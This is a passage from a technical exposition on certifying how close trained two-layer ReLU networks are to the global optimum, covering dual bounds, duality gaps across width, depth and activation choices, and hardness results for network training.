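The vector (0.5, 0.5) is also the residual vector of the optimal network. A certificate for one network can use a dual vector from another, since the lower bound holds for all of them. Someone who has trained ten networks on the same data can compute ten dual values and use the highest as the lower bound for every run.

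Residual scaling works much better close to the optimum. In the earlier three-point problem of Wang and colleagues, rounding the optimal neuron to (0.86, −0.79) gives J = 0.12903, residuals (0.14, 0, −0.07) and M = 0.0990. Because M is below β = 0.1, the residuals need no scaling (s = 1), and the dual value is 0.12775. The rounded network is therefore provably within about 1% of the optimum.

Scaling the residuals differently can improve the bound further. Along the line of multiples of r, the dual value is a parabola that peaks at s = rᵀy/‖r‖². If the peak lies above 1 and M is below β, it helps to scale the residuals up to s = β/M instead of stopping at 1. In the three-point problem, this raises the dual value to 0.12892 and cuts the certified gap to about 0.0001.

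### Why finding M is the hard step

Computing everything in the recipe except M takes one pass over the data. Finding M requires searching all possible neurons for the one whose outputs correlate most strongly with the residuals, which is a non-concave maximisation problem.

Bach describes the search geometrically. He multiplies each input xᵢ by the size of its residual and separates the examples with positive residuals from those with negative ones. For each group, the set of all sums in which every scaled input has a coefficient between 0 and 1 is a zonotope, a convex body with flat faces. M is the Hausdorff distance between the two zonotopes, which is the greatest distance from any point in either one to the other zonotope. In the worked example, the scaled inputs are 0.5 and −1 and both residuals are positive. One zonotope is therefore the interval from −1 to 0.5, the other is the single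 point 0, and the distance is 1. Finding the distance from a given point to a zonotope is a convex problem, but finding the farthest point is not, because that point is a corner and the number of corners grows rapidly with the dimension.

The dual constraint splits into 2P small convex problems. An exact search solves each one with r in place of v and takes the largest answer. The problems share no unknowns, so a computer can solve them in parallel, which is much easier than solving the full convex program. At rank 9, there are still too many patterns to compute an exact answer. Bach notes that for ReLU neurons even approximating the maximum within a constant factor is NP-hard, and *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) starts from the same dual constraint to classify how hard it is to approximate the optimal value.

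Shortcuts such as running gradient ascent from several starting points or checking only a sample of patterns can underestimate M. Then s is too large, v may be infeasible, and the supposed lower bound may lie above p*. In the worked example, someone who checks only the pattern active at x = 1 would estimate M as 0.5, which equals β, and leave the residuals unscaled. They would then compute a dual value of 1.375 and report a gap of zero for a network that is 0.125 above the optimum.

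This error also occurs in larger examples. At a stationary point, if a neuron has no training example exactly on its kink, its activation pattern gives a maximum of exactly β. A search limited to the network's own neurons will therefore return a perfect certificate for any stationary network, however far it is from the global optimum.

Overestimating M loosens the certificate but keeps it valid, because s = min(1, β/M̄) still makes v feasible for any upper bound M̄ on M. A crude upper bound requires no search. Since (xᵢᵀu)₊ lies between 0 and ‖xᵢ‖, M is at most the larger of the sum of rᵢ‖xᵢ‖ over the positive residuals and the sum of |rᵢ|‖xᵢ‖ over the negative ones. In the example, this gives M̄ = 1.5 and a certified gap of 0.778. The bound is usually much too large on real data, because it would be reached only if one neuron could align with every example in the sum at once. Semidefinite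 relaxations can give tighter upper bounds.

### The certificate ignores the width

The certificate can be less informative for a narrow network because the dual value is the same for every width. Suppose the worked example allows only one neuron. The neuron can fit x = 1, giving J = 1.375, or x = −1, giving J = 2.375. The network with J = 1.375 is globally optimal for this architecture, so its suboptimality is zero.

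No dual vector can prove this, because the best dual value is still 1.25 and the certified gap is therefore at least 0.125 for every v. This 0.125 is the duality gap of the one-neuron problem. If a certified gap does not close, the solution may therefore be a wider network rather than better training.

### The violated constraint shows which neuron to add

When M exceeds β, the vector u that attains the maximum describes a neuron worth adding. Add it with size t = ‖u‖|α|, split equally between its hidden and output weights, and with the output sign that matches rᵀ(Xu)₊. J then changes by

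−t(M − β) + ½t²‖(Xu)₊‖².

The first term is the gain in fit minus the extra penalty. The best choice, t = (M − β)/‖(Xu)₊‖², lowers J by (M − β)²/(2‖(Xu)₊‖²). In the worked example, the violating neuron has u = −1, so t = 0.5 and J drops by 0.125 to its global minimum.

One search thus bounds the suboptimality from both sides. In the worked example, the suboptimality is between 0.125 and 0.53125 if the network can add a neuron or already has one with zero weights. Otherwise, only the upper bound holds.

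Repeating the step gives column generation, a method for convex problems with too many variables to list. The algorithm of Bengio and colleagues, which adds one neuron at a time, is of this type and re-optimises all the output weights after each insertion. On the worked example, a run that starts with the neuron at x = 1 takes two rounds:

| Round | Neurons available | J | Residuals | M | Lower bound |
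|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 1 | 1.375 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.84375 |
| 2 | u = 1 and u = −1 | 1.25 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The upper and lower bounds meet in the second round, and the algorithm stops with a proof of optimality.

The proof depends on an exact search for each new neuron. For higher-dimensional inputs, Bengio and colleagues used faster substitutes, such as a linear support vector machine (a classifier trained with the hinge loss), which don't guarantee reaching the global optimum. On a simple toy data set, the substitutes did not come as close to the optimum as they had hoped. The algorithm did come close when they also adjusted the hidden weights of the existing neurons by gradient descent after each insertion, which apparently made up for the poor choice of neurons. They needed the exact search to confirm how close it came, so they could check this only on two-dimensional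 data, where that search is fast.

Bach arrives at the same search through the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, also called conditional gradient, after replacing the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the total size Σⱼ‖uⱼ‖|αⱼ|. At step t, the algorithm finds the neuron most correlated with the residuals. It then moves the current predictions a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way towards those of a network containing only that neuron, with size δ. The excess loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

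The search also produces a certificate for the budgeted problem. Because the loss is convex in the predictions, the loss of the current network exceeds the best loss within the budget by at most

δM − rᵀf(X).

The optimal network in the worked example has size 2, so we set δ = 2. The bound for the stuck network is then 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. This certificate is also loose, since the network's loss is only 0.375 above the optimum, and it depends on M in the same way.

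An approximate search would be enough if it always found a neuron whose correlation is at least 1/κ of the true maximum, for a known κ. Then κ times the value it finds would be an upper bound on M, and the residual certificate would be valid. Bach shows that a modified Frank–Wolfe algorithm using such a search does at least as well as the best network with the smaller budget δ/κ, but adds that such search methods are not available in general.

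### Haeffele and Vidal's test with a zero neuron

Haeffele and Vidal (2015) prove in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* that a local minimum is global if some neuron has all its weights at zero. Their theorem covers many models besides neural networks, but it requires a differentiable convex loss and a penalty that scales with the same power of the weights as the model's output. A two-layer ReLU network with weight decay meets the condition on the penalty, because multiplying every weight by √2 doubles both the penalty and the output.

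For this network, the proof amounts to a search for a violated dual constraint. Give the zero neuron hidden weights √ε·u, with u of length one, and an output weight of √ε or −√ε, whichever sign helps. J changes by

ε(β − |rᵀ(Xu)₊|)

plus a term of order ε². If some u made the bracket negative, a small enough ε would lower J, and the point would not be a local minimum. So M ≤ β. A local minimum is also stationary, so the formula for stationary networks applies with s = 1, and the certified gap is zero.

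A trained network may have no neuron at zero. Haeffele and Vidal's corollary covers this case by appending a zero neuron. If the enlarged network is still at a local minimum, the original network is globally optimal. In the worked example, moving the appended neuron to hidden weight −√ε and output weight √ε changes J by −0.5ε + 0.5ε², which is negative for every ε between 0 and 1. The enlarged network is therefore not at a local minimum, and the test does not certify the original. This is the correct result if two neurons are allowed. However, the network also fails the test when only one neuron is allowed, even though it is optimal for that architecture, so failing the test does not establish whether a network of fixed width is optimal.

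The theorem applies only to local minima, so a zero neuron and a zero gradient don't guarantee optimality. For example, a two-neuron network that uses one neuron for x = 1 and has the other at exactly zero is stationary, with J = 1.375, but it is neither a local minimum nor optimal.

If instead both neurons have equal positive weights and together predict 1.5, the point is a true local minimum, and the theorem doesn't apply because neither neuron is zero. Haeffele and Vidal describe an algorithm for this case. It looks for numbers θⱼ, not all zero, for which Σⱼ θⱼ(Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ = 0, and scales them so that the smallest is −1. Multiplying the weights of each neuron j by √(1 + θⱼ) then leaves the predictions and the total penalty unchanged and sets at least one neuron to zero. (The algorithm as printed has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would not produce a zero neuron.) In the example,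 θ = (1, −1) leaves one neuron making the whole prediction and sets the other to zero. The zero neuron can then turn towards x = −1 and lower J. If no such θ exists, the algorithm appends a zero neuron. It never needs more than n + 1 neurons for a single output.

Haeffele and Vidal caution that their results are hard to apply, since many training algorithms guarantee only a stationary point and checking whether it is a local minimum can be difficult. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks*, give an algorithm for this check on the empirical risk, the loss on the training data. It takes any weights of a two-layer ReLU network and either classifies them as a local minimum or a second-order stationary point, or returns a direction that lowers the loss.

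Examples that lie exactly on a neuron's kink, where the ReLU has no unique slope, make the check difficult. With k such cases, the neighbourhood of a point may split into as many as 2ᵏ regions. Yun and colleagues avoid checking every region by solving one convex quadratic program for each hidden neuron, then one or a few non-convex ones. The running time is exponential only in the number of inequality constraints in the last step, and that number was zero or very small in their experiments. An appended zero neuron is a much harder case because its weights are zero, so every training example lies on its kink. Finding a descent direction for it means finding a u with |rᵀ(Xu)₊| above β. Haeffele and Vidal call this the polar problem and describe it as often the limiting factor in practice.

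The test does not carry over to deeper networks with ordinary weight decay. With three or more layers, the output grows with the third or a higher power of the weights, but the penalty grows with the square. Haeffele and Vidal show that the all-zero network is then always a local minimum. For the same reason, no small change to an appended zero subnetwork would lower the objective, whatever the data, so passing the test would not be evidence of global optimality. Even with a penalty that grows with the same power of the weights as the output, the test requires appending an entire parallel network with the same architecture.

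### A yes-or-no check in polynomial time

Wang and colleagues avoid the question of local minima by testing the network against the convex program. Their check has three steps.

The first step is to bring the network into what they call minimal form. Each neuron must have ‖uⱼ‖ = |αⱼ|, and no two non-zero neurons may have both the same output-weight sign and the same pattern of positive, zero and negative products xᵢᵀuⱼ across the examples. They prove that every stationary point is already close to this form, because neurons that match in both respects point in the same direction and can be merged without changing the predictions or J.

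The second step is to convert each neuron into the vector wᵢ = |αⱼ|uⱼ of the convex program and place it in the slot for the neuron's pattern and sign. All other slots are zero.

The third step checks the program's optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. With squared loss and a positive output weight, a pattern in use needs a vector λ with no negative entries such that

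XᵀDᵢr + Xᵀ(2Dᵢ − I)λ = β wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖,

where λ may be positive only for examples on the neuron's kink. A pattern not in use needs only some λ ≥ 0 for which the left side has length at most β. For negative output weights, −r replaces r. If all the conditions hold, the network is globally optimal.

In the worked example, the pattern active at x = 1 satisfies the condition with λ = 0, since both sides equal 0.5. The pattern active at x = −1 is unused, and the left side of its condition is −1 − λ₁ − λ₂. This has absolute value at least 1 for any allowed λ, so the condition fails. The failure again identifies a neuron with a negative hidden weight and a positive output weight.

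The conditions for unused patterns are the dual constraints evaluated at v = r, so the check is whether M ≤ β and stationarity holds for the neurons in use. Researchers on infinitely wide networks use the same two conditions. *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, defines a "dual certificate" as a function over all possible neurons. In the notation used here, this function is vᵀ(Xu)₊/β, which must stay between −1 and 1 and equal the sign of the output weight at every neuron in use. Such a certificate proves exact optimality but does not measure an optimality gap.

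Wang and colleagues' check runs in time polynomial in n for data of fixed rank, with the same exponent problem as the exact search for M. Three further conditions matter in use:

- The network has to be in minimal form before the test.
- A failed test proves suboptimality only if the network has at least m* neurons. The one-neuron network in the example fails although it is optimal for its width.
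- The equations for neurons in use hold exactly only at a stationary point. SGD stops near one, so a user has to allow some tolerance, and a tolerance on the equations does not say how far J is from p*.

Residual scaling avoids the last problem. It needs the same patterns but works with any weights, and it gives a value in the units of J.

### Few published certificates

Few papers seem to report certified gaps for networks trained by SGD. Pilanci and Ergen noted that the dual could be used to compute them, but their remark gave no procedure. Wang and colleagues ran gradient descent twice on a problem with three training examples, using a network of five neurons. Up to numerical tolerance, every neuron ended in the direction of the optimal vector, and the network had the form that their theory requires of an optimal one. This evidence is sound, but the problem is very small and the check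 requires having already solved the convex program.

The closest recent results come from Yeganegi and colleagues, who computed upper bounds on the gap for part of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on a task with a known optimum. The bounds were 1.74 to 3.02 times the true gap. Yeganegi and colleagues derived them from the improvements achieved by trial modifications that together covered all 240 audited output directions, not from the dual of ReLU training.

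One likely reason for the scarcity is that the certificate is easiest to compute when it is least needed. On low-dimensional data, a computer can go through all the patterns to find M, but it can often also solve the convex program and obtain p* itself. On high-dimensional data, neither is possible, and the tightness of the certificate depends on how tight an upper bound on M is available.

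## Theorems on when the duality gap vanishes

The certified gap of a trained network is at least the duality gap p* − d*, whatever dual vector is used. The duality gap is zero for a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay, one output and at least m* neurons. It can be positive with fewer neurons, a different penalty or activation function, or more layers, and in some of these cases the dual bound is useless.

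### Width

The duality gap is always positive for networks with fewer than m* neurons. If such a network attained d*, merging its neurons would give an optimal solution of the convex program with fewer than m* non-zero vectors, which contradicts the definition of m* as the smallest possible number. The one-neuron network in the earlier worked example is too narrow in this sense, and its gap is 0.125.

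A result by d’Aspremont and Pilanci (2020), in *Global Convergence of Frank Wolfe on One Hidden Layer Networks*, limits how large the gap can be. Like Bach, they cap the network's total size at δ and run the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which can add one neuron per step. After T steps, the squared loss (without the factor ½) is at most

4R²δ²/(T + 1)

above the optimum for infinitely many neurons, where R² is the largest value of ‖(Xu)₊‖² over hidden weights of length one. A network with about T neurons therefore comes this close, and the duality gap at that width is no larger. Doubling the width roughly halves the bound.

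Constructing the network and computing M require the same exact neuron search, which d'Aspremont and Pilanci show becomes convex when the data matrix is "spike-free". Whitened data, in which the examples have length one and are at right angles to each other, meet this condition. Being spike-free seems to require at least about as many input dimensions as examples. In simulations with 20-dimensional random data, a necessary condition for it began to fail soon after the number of examples passed 20.

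Extra neurons beyond m* do not lower p* any further, but they change the set of optimal networks. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, describe the changes for any strictly convex loss, provided the all-zero network is not the only optimum:

- At m = m*, only finitely many weight settings are optimal.
- From m* + 1, an optimal neuron can split into two that share its work in any proportion, so some optima form continuous families.
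- At a second critical width M*, at least one optimum is still isolated from all the others. M* is the size of the largest optimal network whose neurons have linearly independent outputs on the training set.
- From M* + 1, no optimum is isolated.
- Once m reaches n + 1 or m* + M*, whichever is smaller, all optimal networks form one connected set.

Their example has two training points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. The neurons have penalised biases, and β = 0.1. With one neuron, the only optimal network outputs 0.95 for every x. With two neurons, that flat function is still optimal, but so is a network that uses one neuron for each point. Both predict 0.95 at the training points and have J = 0.0975, but the second network predicts 0.475 at x = 0 and about 4.35 at x = 10. With three neurons, a continuous path of optimal networks connects the two functions. Both have zero suboptimality,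 so a certificate cannot distinguish them.

Kim and colleagues also constructed a five-point data set that infinitely many networks fit exactly with weights of the smallest possible overall size. Gradient descent with ten neurons found different networks of this kind from different starting weights. This is direct evidence that gradient training can reach the optimum, though on a tiny one-dimensional problem.

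With at least n + 1 neurons, there is a continuous path from any weights to any global optimum along which J never increases. SGD may not follow this path, because it may have flat stretches where the gradient gives no direction, as at the two-neuron local minimum in the worked example.

### Penalty and activation function

The penalty has to grow at the same rate as the network's output. Under weight decay, a balanced neuron of size s = ‖u‖|α| has a penalty of βs, and its outputs are also proportional to s. In the dual problem, we therefore compare βs with Ms, where M is now computed for v instead of the residuals.

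Now suppose the penalty sums the q-th powers of the norms, so that a balanced neuron has a penalty proportional to s^(q/2). If q is below 2, the term Ms outgrows the penalty as s increases, for any M above zero. Only a v with M = 0 then gives a finite bound, and d* falls to the lowest loss a wide network could reach without a penalty, which is usually zero. If q is above 2, replacing one neuron with k smaller copies divides the total penalty by k^(q/2 − 1). The optimum then keeps falling as the network widens, and no finite critical width exists.

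With β = 0, the dual value is again the lowest unpenalised loss. The duality gap is zero for wide networks, but the dual bound is usually zero too.

The activation function matters because the proof moves size from the hidden weights to the output weights. This works for the ReLU, the leaky ReLU and linear neurons, whose outputs scale with their inputs. It fails for tanh, whose outputs level off at ±1. A width-independent lower bound is still available for an activation σ of this kind, by requiring

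|vᵀσ(Xu)| ≤ β‖u‖ for every u of every length,

but the proof that n + 1 neurons close the gap no longer applies.

A threshold neuron, which outputs 1 when xᵀu ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, fails in a different way. Its hidden weights can shrink towards zero without changing its output, which leaves only the penalty (β/2)α². Splitting the neuron into k copies divides this penalty by k, as with q above 2. Giving each neuron a trainable jump height h and penalising (β/2)(h² + α²) solves the problem, because the penalty on a balanced neuron is then β|hα|, which is proportional to the size of its output, |hα|, so splitting no longer reduces the total.

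### Depth

Adding layers creates the same mismatch as setting q below 2. In a chain of L layers whose norms multiply to s, the smallest sum-of-squares penalty is (βL/2)s^(2/L). This equals βs when L = 2, but for L ≥ 3 the exponent is below 1, so the direct dual gives only a trivial bound.

In *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, Wang and colleagues get a better bound by treating the early layers separately. They look for the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, which corresponds to weight decay with β close to zero. They cap the Frobenius norm of each of the first L − 2 layers at t and the length of each column of the next layer at one, which leaves only the sum of the row lengths of the last layer to minimise. Adding (L − 2)t²/2 for the capped layers and minimising over t recovers the original problem.

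For deep linear networks, which have no activation function, both optimal values have closed forms. Let A = X†Y, where Y holds the targets and X† is the pseudo-inverse of X. A is the smallest linear map that fits the data. If its non-zero singular values are σ₁, …, σᵣ and every hidden layer has at least r neurons, then

P(t) = t^−(L−2) (Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L))^(L/2) for the network, and

D(t) = t^−(L−2) Σᵢ σᵢ for its dual.

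For L ≥ 3, the network's value and the dual value agree only if A has a single non-zero singular value. Wang and colleagues state the condition as all singular values being equal, but their own formulas contradict this. If A is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, both singular values are 1, but for L = 3 and t = 1 the network's value is 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83 and the dual value is 2. The next table shows the values for this A at several depths. The last two columns include the cost of the early layers.

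| Layers L | P(1) | D(1) | Smallest total penalty | Lower bound from the dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | 3 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 5.74 |

At ten layers, the bound is little more than half the true minimum.

The gap arises because the network's two outputs share their early layers. With L = 3, the first layer has a total norm of 1 to divide between two independent directions. Each direction gets 1/√2, so the last layer must scale each one up by √2, for a total of 2√2. The dual value is that of a different network, in which every direction has its own first layer of norm 1, so the last layer's total is only 1 + 1 = 2.

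Wang and colleagues also cover the cases between these extremes, where the network shares its first l layers and separates the later ones. The exponent 2/L in the formula then becomes 2/(l + 2). For L = 4 in the same example, the value is 2 with no shared layers, 2.83 with one and 4 with two.

With one output, A is a single column and has only one non-zero singular value, so a deep linear network has no duality gap at any depth. With several outputs the gap can be positive, but the global optimum is still known. If A has singular values σᵢ, the smallest total penalty is (L/2)Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L), and every layer of an optimal network has the singular values σᵢ^(1/L). Anyone who trains a deep linear network to an exact fit can therefore calculate its excess penalty without a dual.

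For three-layer ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues have formulas for whitened data whose target columns are at right angles to each other. If aⱼ is the length of the positive part of target column j and bⱼ the length of its negative part, then

P(t) = t⁻¹ (Σⱼ (aⱼ^(2/3) + bⱼ^(2/3)))^(3/2) and D(t) = t⁻¹ Σⱼ (aⱼ + bⱼ).

In a classification problem with ten classes of 100 examples each, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, every aⱼ is 10 and every bⱼ is 0. P(1) is therefore about 316 and D(1) is 100. With the first layer's penalty included, the smallest total penalty is about 69.6 and the lower bound is about 32.3. Even if a network attained the smallest penalty, a certificate based on this bound could not rule out that its penalty was more than twice the minimum.

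The paper also states that a three-layer ReLU network with one output has no gap when X has rank one. This seems to need an extra condition. For example, the data could be x = 1 with target 1 and x = −1 with target −1. The first-layer neurons active at x = 1 are all inactive at x = −1, so the norm t is split between the two examples. Their targets have opposite signs, so they also need separate neurons in the second layer. The optimal primal value is therefore 2√2/t, while the dual value is 2/t. If both targets are 1, a single second-layer neuron can fit both examples, and both values are 2/t.

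### Parallel branches

The dual value is the optimal value of a network with separate branches, so one way to close the gap is to train such a network. A parallel network runs m complete L-layer networks on the same input and adds their outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that its duality gap is zero at any depth, for linear and ReLU activations, if it has enough branches. At most nK + 1 branches are needed for n examples and K outputs.

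The theorem also requires penalizing the L-th power of each layer's norm instead of the square. The penalty on a branch of size s is then (L/2)s, which is proportional to the branch's output. With ordinary weight decay, the penalty is still (L/2)s^(2/L) per branch, and separating the branches does not help close the duality gap.

The proofs cover exact fits with the smallest possible weights, and Wang and colleagues expect the results to extend to regularised training in general. For three-layer networks with one output and cubed norms, Kim and colleagues add that the columns of the optimal first-layer matrices can point only in a finite set of directions determined by the dual solution.

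An ordinary unbranched network can also have zero gap if the penalty applies to each singular value separately. *Deep Neural Networks with Multi-Branch Architectures Are Less Non-Convex* (Zhang, Shao and Salakhutdinov, 2018) proves this for deep linear networks with squared loss. The penalty is the sum of the L-th powers of all the layers' singular values, divided by L. In the identity example with three layers, every layer can be the identity, so the penalty is (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2, which matches the dual value in the table above. Cubing each layer's Frobenius norm instead would give 2.83. The theorem requires the penalty strength to be below the smallest non-zero singular value of the part of the targets that a linear map can fit. For the first layer, the penalty applies to the layer's outputs on the data rather than to its weights.

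### The Shapley–Folkman argument

Adding branches reduces the relative size of the gap even when the penalty does not match the output. The set {0, 1} is not convex because it lacks the numbers in between. The average of two members can also be ½, and the average of I members can be any multiple of 1/I from 0 to 1, so the holes shrink as I grows. The Shapley–Folkman lemma generalises this. It states that any point in the convex hull of a sum of I sets in k-dimensional space is a sum of one point per set, where at most k of the points come from their set's convex hull instead of the set itself. The non-convexity of the sum is therefore bounded by that of k sets, however large I is.

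Zhang and colleagues apply the lemma to a network that averages I branches, each of which can have any depth and any continuous activation function. The weights of each branch lie in a bounded set, and a convex constraint limits their average size. The result is

0 ≤ p* − d* ≤ 2Δ/I,

where Δ measures how far the worst single branch is from its own convex relaxation. With ten branches the gap is at most 0.2Δ, and with 100 at most 0.02Δ.

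The constant is only 2 because of a strong assumption about the loss. Zhang and colleagues use a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)/τ), with τ so large that the loss never reaches zero. The loss is then linear in the network's output, so each branch contributes to it separately, and the lemma has to handle only two quantities, the loss and the constraint. They report experiments with smaller τ and other losses that agree with the theory, but leave the proof for general losses open.

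They also argue that a smaller gap typically makes a network easier to train. The worked example is a counterexample, because with two neurons its duality gap is zero but gradient training can still stop 0.125 above the optimum. A small gap also doesn't necessarily make certificates easy to compute. Zhang and colleagues note that their dual problem has only one unknown but its objective is hard to evaluate.

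With squared loss the lemma gives a weaker bound, because the loss couples the branches through all n predictions. d’Aspremont and Pilanci work this out for one hidden layer with no penalty but a cap δ on the size of each weight. They write the network's predictions as n equations and split each into two inequalities. The lemma then shows that d* is at least the best loss of a network whose predictions may deviate from these equations by

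ρ × (the sum of the 2n + 1 largest output weights, in absolute value),

where ρ measures how far a neuron's output is from being a convex function of its weights.

In the mean-field limit, where n stays fixed while the number of neurons grows and δ shrinks to zero, this deviation vanishes and so does the gap. For 1,000 examples, the sum covers 2,001 neurons, so the bound is informative only for networks much wider than that. It also requires the output to be spread over many neurons, whereas an optimal network with weight decay can use only n + 1. The exact result at width n + 1 is therefore stronger for networks made only of ReLU neurons, while the Shapley–Folkman bound is more useful for networks that mix different kinds of neurons.

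### Several outputs and other architectures

The two-layer proof also works for any network that sums the outputs of separate units, as long as scaling a unit's weights multiplies its outputs and its penalty by the same factor. With n examples and K outputs, the predictions have nK entries instead of n, so Carathéodory's theorem gives a bound of nK + 1 units.

For two-layer ReLU networks with K outputs, Kim and colleagues prove that nK + 1 neurons also guarantee a path to any global optimum along which J never rises. For a data set with 50,000 examples and ten classes, this bound is 500,001 neurons, though the true critical width may be far smaller.

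The dual constraint is also harder to check when the network has several outputs. The dual variable V is then a matrix, and the constraint is ‖Vᵀ(Xu)₊‖ ≤ β for every unit vector u. Within one activation pattern, finding the worst neuron means maximising the length of a vector, whereas with one output it means maximising a linear function. The problem is therefore no longer convex, and exact formulations lead to copositive programs, which are convex but hard to solve.

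The table applies the scaling condition to other architectures with a single layer of units. An attention head, the basic unit of a transformer, uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute weights that determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others, and a value matrix to transform what it passes on. A spiking neuron emits a pulse whenever its accumulated input crosses a threshold.

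| Architecture | Regulariser | Condition | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons, K outputs | weight decay | nK + 1 neurons | zero gap, but the constraint is hard to check |
| Threshold neurons, one output | squares of output weight and jump height | n + 1 neurons | zero gap; the program is a lasso over activation patterns |
| Convolution, ReLU outputs of each filter summed over the image | weight decay | n + 1 filters for one output | zero gap |
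| Linear or ReLU attention, query and key merged into one matrix | weight decay | one head more than the number of predicted values | zero gap |
| Linear or ReLU attention, separate query, key and value matrices | weight decay | none is enough | useless direct dual, as for three layers |
| Softmax attention | weight decay on all matrices | scaling condition fails | no zero-gap guarantee from this argument |
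| Spiking neurons, output weights applied to pulse counts | absolute values of output weights only | n + 1 neurons for one output | zero gap, since only finitely many pulse patterns exist |

For spiking neurons, weight decay on the input weights would break the scaling condition, because halving those weights can stop a neuron from firing. Softmax attention fails the condition for a similar reason. The softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so doubling the query matrix changes how concentrated those weights are but does not double the head's output.

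None of these theorems covers the residual transformers used in practice with standard weight decay. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, and the next block takes that sum as its own input. The blocks therefore form a chain rather than a sum of separate units, and the problem with depth returns. Normalisation layers add another mismatch because they rescale their inputs to a standard size, so the weights just before them can often shrink with almost no effect on the output. The multi-branch bound of Zhang and colleagues allows a whole transformer as a branch, but a single model then has I = 1, and the bound of 2Δ is uninformative about its duality gap.

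## Theorems on sampled programs and on the points gradient methods reach

The convex program for two-layer ReLU training has too many activation patterns to solve exactly unless the data matrix has very low rank, and hardness theorems make a much faster exact method unlikely. Researchers therefore solve the program on a sample of the patterns. Gradient training does something similar without sampling, because each network it can settle on is the exact solution of the program restricted to that network's own patterns. If the network is wide enough, its distance from the optimum depends only on the patterns it lacks.

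### Hardness with and without weight decay

Most hardness results concern whether a network trained without weight decay can fit its data exactly. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, proved that this question is NP-hard for a network with two hidden ReLU neurons and a third ReLU at the output. They turned a known hard problem, separating two sets of points with two hyperplanes, into a training problem by adding two input dimensions and 12 data points. The difficulty comes from high-dimensional inputs, since they also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the same network when the input dimension is fixed.

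Low dimension no longer helps once the number of neurons can grow. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that exact fitting with an ordinary two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs. Their proof encodes a logic problem as data points in the plane. The points force the network's function to be zero except on raised stripes, each made of four neurons, and the angle of a stripe represents one of several discrete choices. Because it is hard even to tell zero error from positive error, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within any constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP.

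This does not contradict the convex program's polynomial running time for data of fixed rank, because the program includes weight decay and assumes a wide network. The width matters more than the weight decay, which Zeger and Pilanci emphasise. For a narrow network with weight decay and a tiny β, the optimal value is almost zero if an exact fit exists and larger if none does. Finding that value would therefore determine whether an exact fit exists, so it is as hard as before.

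Nor do weight decay and a large width make training easy in high dimensions. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* proves that it is NP-hard to come within about 0.6% of the optimum for the hinge loss with weight decay. The same holds for the max-margin problem, which looks for the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1. The obstacle is the search for M, the largest correlation between any neuron and the dual vector v. If every label is +1, no entry of v is negative, and

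M² = max over z in {0, 1}ⁿ of ‖Σᵢ zᵢvᵢxᵢ‖².

The search has to find the subset of scaled examples whose sum is the longest vector. This is a form of Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that the edges between them have the largest total weight.

These hard data sets contain a single class, so the only difficulty is keeping the weights small. The paper also gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that solves them with a relative error of at most about 25%. This guarantee holds whenever no two examples from different classes have a positive inner product, which is trivially true with one class. For other losses, the hardness theorem requires the dual objective to grow at least in proportion to v. Squared loss fails this condition because of the term −½‖v‖², so the 0.6% result does not cover the objective J used here.

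Some finer bounds on running time relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Froese and Hertrich used it to rule out any algorithm that fits data exactly with four ReLU neurons and whose running time is a power of n with an exponent that grows more slowly than the input dimension d. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, so these bounds have lost their support but nobody has disproved them. The NP-hardness results are unaffected because they assume only P ≠ NP. The algorithm behind the refutation applies to 3-SAT and related problems. It does not make network training faster, and it gives nothing new for other hard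 problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

### Stationary points are optima of sampled programs

Wang and colleagues proved that every stationary point of two-layer training is a global optimum of a convex program restricted to a subset of the patterns. Ergen and Pilanci extended the theorem to other activation functions made of two straight pieces, such as the leaky ReLU. The proof takes a few lines when no example lies exactly on a neuron's kink. Let r be the residual vector, and take a neuron with pattern D, hidden weights u and a positive output weight α. Setting the gradient to zero gives ‖u‖ = α and

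XᵀDr = βu/‖u‖.

This is the program's optimality condition for a pattern in use, and it also limits every other neuron with the same pattern. If w is such a neuron's unit-length weight vector, then |rᵀDXw| = β|uᵀw|/‖u‖, which is at most β. For a negative output weight, −r replaces r and the conclusion is the same. The network therefore satisfies all the optimality conditions that involve its own patterns. Since the program is convex, these are enough for a global optimum.

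The theorem counts only the patterns of non-zero neurons, because a neuron with all its weights at zero is stationary for any data. In the earlier one-neuron example, training from a negative hidden weight ends with the neuron at zero and J = 2, which is the optimal value of a program with no patterns. If a training example xᵢ lies exactly on a neuron's kink, the theorem still holds if the program includes the extra constraint xᵢᵀu = 0 to keep it there.

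Each restricted program has a single optimal value, and the number of possible restrictions is finite. J can therefore take only finitely many values at stationary points. In the worked example with x = 1, y = 2 and x = −1, y = 1 and β = 0.5, there are four:

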